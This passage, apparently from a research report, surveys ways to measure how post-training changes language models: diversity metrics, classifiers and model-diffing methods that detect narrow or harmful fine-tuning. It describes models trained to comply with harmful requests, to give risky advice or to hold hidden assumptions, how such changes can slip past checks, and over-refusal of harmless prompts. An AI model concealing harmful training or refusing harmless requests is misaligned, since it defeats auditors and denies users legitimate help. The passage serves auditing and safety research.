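A model can lose variety by making fewer mistakes, as Olmo 3 mostly did on one coding test. Measuring diversity only among correct answers, on problems both checkpoints can solve, removes most of this effect.

A classifier can be nearly perfect for an uninteresting reason, such as a developer having trained the model to put its answers in a table. One remedy is to ask both checkpoints for plain text of a fixed length. Sun and colleagues' classifier told four post-trained models apart with 96% accuracy, which fell only to 91% when the models were asked for plain text and to 93% when their length was limited instead. Differences that remain after such controls are more likely to concern wording or content. Yun and colleagues found that the chat template can narrow answers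 by itself, so changing the template between checkpoints would spoil the comparison.

Refusals are the hardest case because the four measurements can't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. In Samuel and colleagues' tests, the three base models fulfilled 41% to 55% of harmful requests and the post-trained versions fulfilled 4% to 23%. A model that refuses all such requests in similar words has low entropy, low semantic diversity and answers that a classifier can easily recognise, which is acceptable if the refusals are justified. Reporting results for harmful requests separately keeps them from lowering the overall diversity score. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous is also useful, because a model that refuses those too has changed for the worse.

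### Misses

If one checkpoint refuses a certain kind of harmful request 95% of the time and the next complies 95% of the time, the entropy of that choice is the same in both, at 0.20 nats. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a real change in this direction, in which OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, traced the change to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour significantly.

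A classifier would easily detect the invented change on the affected requests, where its AUROC could be 0.95. But if those requests make up 1% of the prompts and nothing else changes, no classifier can have an AUROC above 0.51 over the whole set. Grouping the prompts helps only if someone thought to include that kind of request. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which test only for risks people have already thought of.

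A large harmless change can also hide a small harmful one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On a varied set of real user requests, the difference in harmful advice showed up in only 3.4% of cases, while the average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68. A classifier could separate the two models almost perfectly by length without detecting the difference in advice.

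Kempf and colleagues had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, then grouped the descriptions. This method found the harmful advice but failed on another model, which researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the prompts gave that model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and it rarely revealed it even when they did.

### Recovering what training put in

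Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes find out what it was trained on without having to find prompts that reveal it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or a love of cats. They ran each model and its version from before fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random web pages, and averaged the difference in their internal activations. They then translated this difference into related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which made the output resemble the fine-tuning data.

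An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts, did so in 39%. But the method depends on the training being narrow. The agents mostly failed when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text. Broad chat training also left little or no trace. The method is therefore better suited to detecting narrow training than to describing post-training as a whole.

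*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits instead of activations. At each position in ordinary text, it lists the tokens whose logits rose most during fine-tuning, then finds the tokens that appear most often in these lists. A model trained on cake recipes may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. The method worked better than that of Minder and colleagues, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as recipes. In a model with many implanted biases, the method found words related to about a third of them.

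Amplifying the logit differences between a fine-tuned model and the original can also make a rare behaviour common enough to observe. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the harmful one from 0.01% to 0.1%. Its log-odds rise by about 2.3, and adding that difference twice more brings its probability to about 9%. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses this method to look for behaviours that standard tests miss. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also applies it in reverse, pushing past the original model to bring out failures that fine-tuning suppressed. Amplification shows that a behaviour exists, but not how often users will meet it, because the amplified rate differs from the real one.

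Changes in a model's weights can reveal harmful training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned four models on sets of 100 examples, varying the share that showed compliance with harmful requests from none to all. They scored each model by comparing its change in weights with the changes from purely harmful and purely harmless training. The scores ranked the models almost perfectly by their share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of about 0.99. When they kept the harmful requests but replaced the compliant answers with refusals, the score stayed low, so it reflects what the model learned to do and not just the subject of the requests. The method can detect harmful changes that entropy can miss. However, it requires reference models already trained on that kind of harm, and a full post-training run changes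 a model far more than 100 examples do.

A model's outputs are sometimes enough to show what training did. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words occur in 88.3% of them, including the names Elias and Mara and the profession of clockmaker. These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but they appear in preference data that all four models' developers probably used. Adding a list of overused words to the check therefore takes little work and can help identify the data responsible.

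### Practical limits

A developer can run this whole check, but outsiders often can't calculate the full entropy at each step because many companies hide their models' token probabilities. Semantic diversity, stated confidence and the classifier need only sampled answers. So does the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares the similarity of answers within and between two sets to test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that needs probabilities from a trusted reference model but not from the hidden one. Both methods were designed to check whether a service is running the model it advertises, so they can detect a difference but don't show what it is.

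Many companies also never release their base models. Outsiders can instead compare successive releases, as Kempf and colleagues did with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change they say Google hadn't documented. But comparing two finished models can't show which stage of training caused a change, and it can't reveal narrowing that both versions share.

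Finally, the result depends on the detector or classifier used. Commercial detectors change between versions, so a rise in the detection rate may come from a change in the detector rather than the model. Developers can avoid this by saving the answers and rescoring them all with one version. Results from a developer's own classifier also depend on how capable it is. When Sun and colleagues tried to identify which of four base models had written a text, an older embedding model, BERT, was right 66% of the time and a newer one 87%. A low AUROC may therefore mean only that the classifier was too weak, and scores from different checkpoints are comparable only if the prompts, the classifier and the amount of its training data stay the same.
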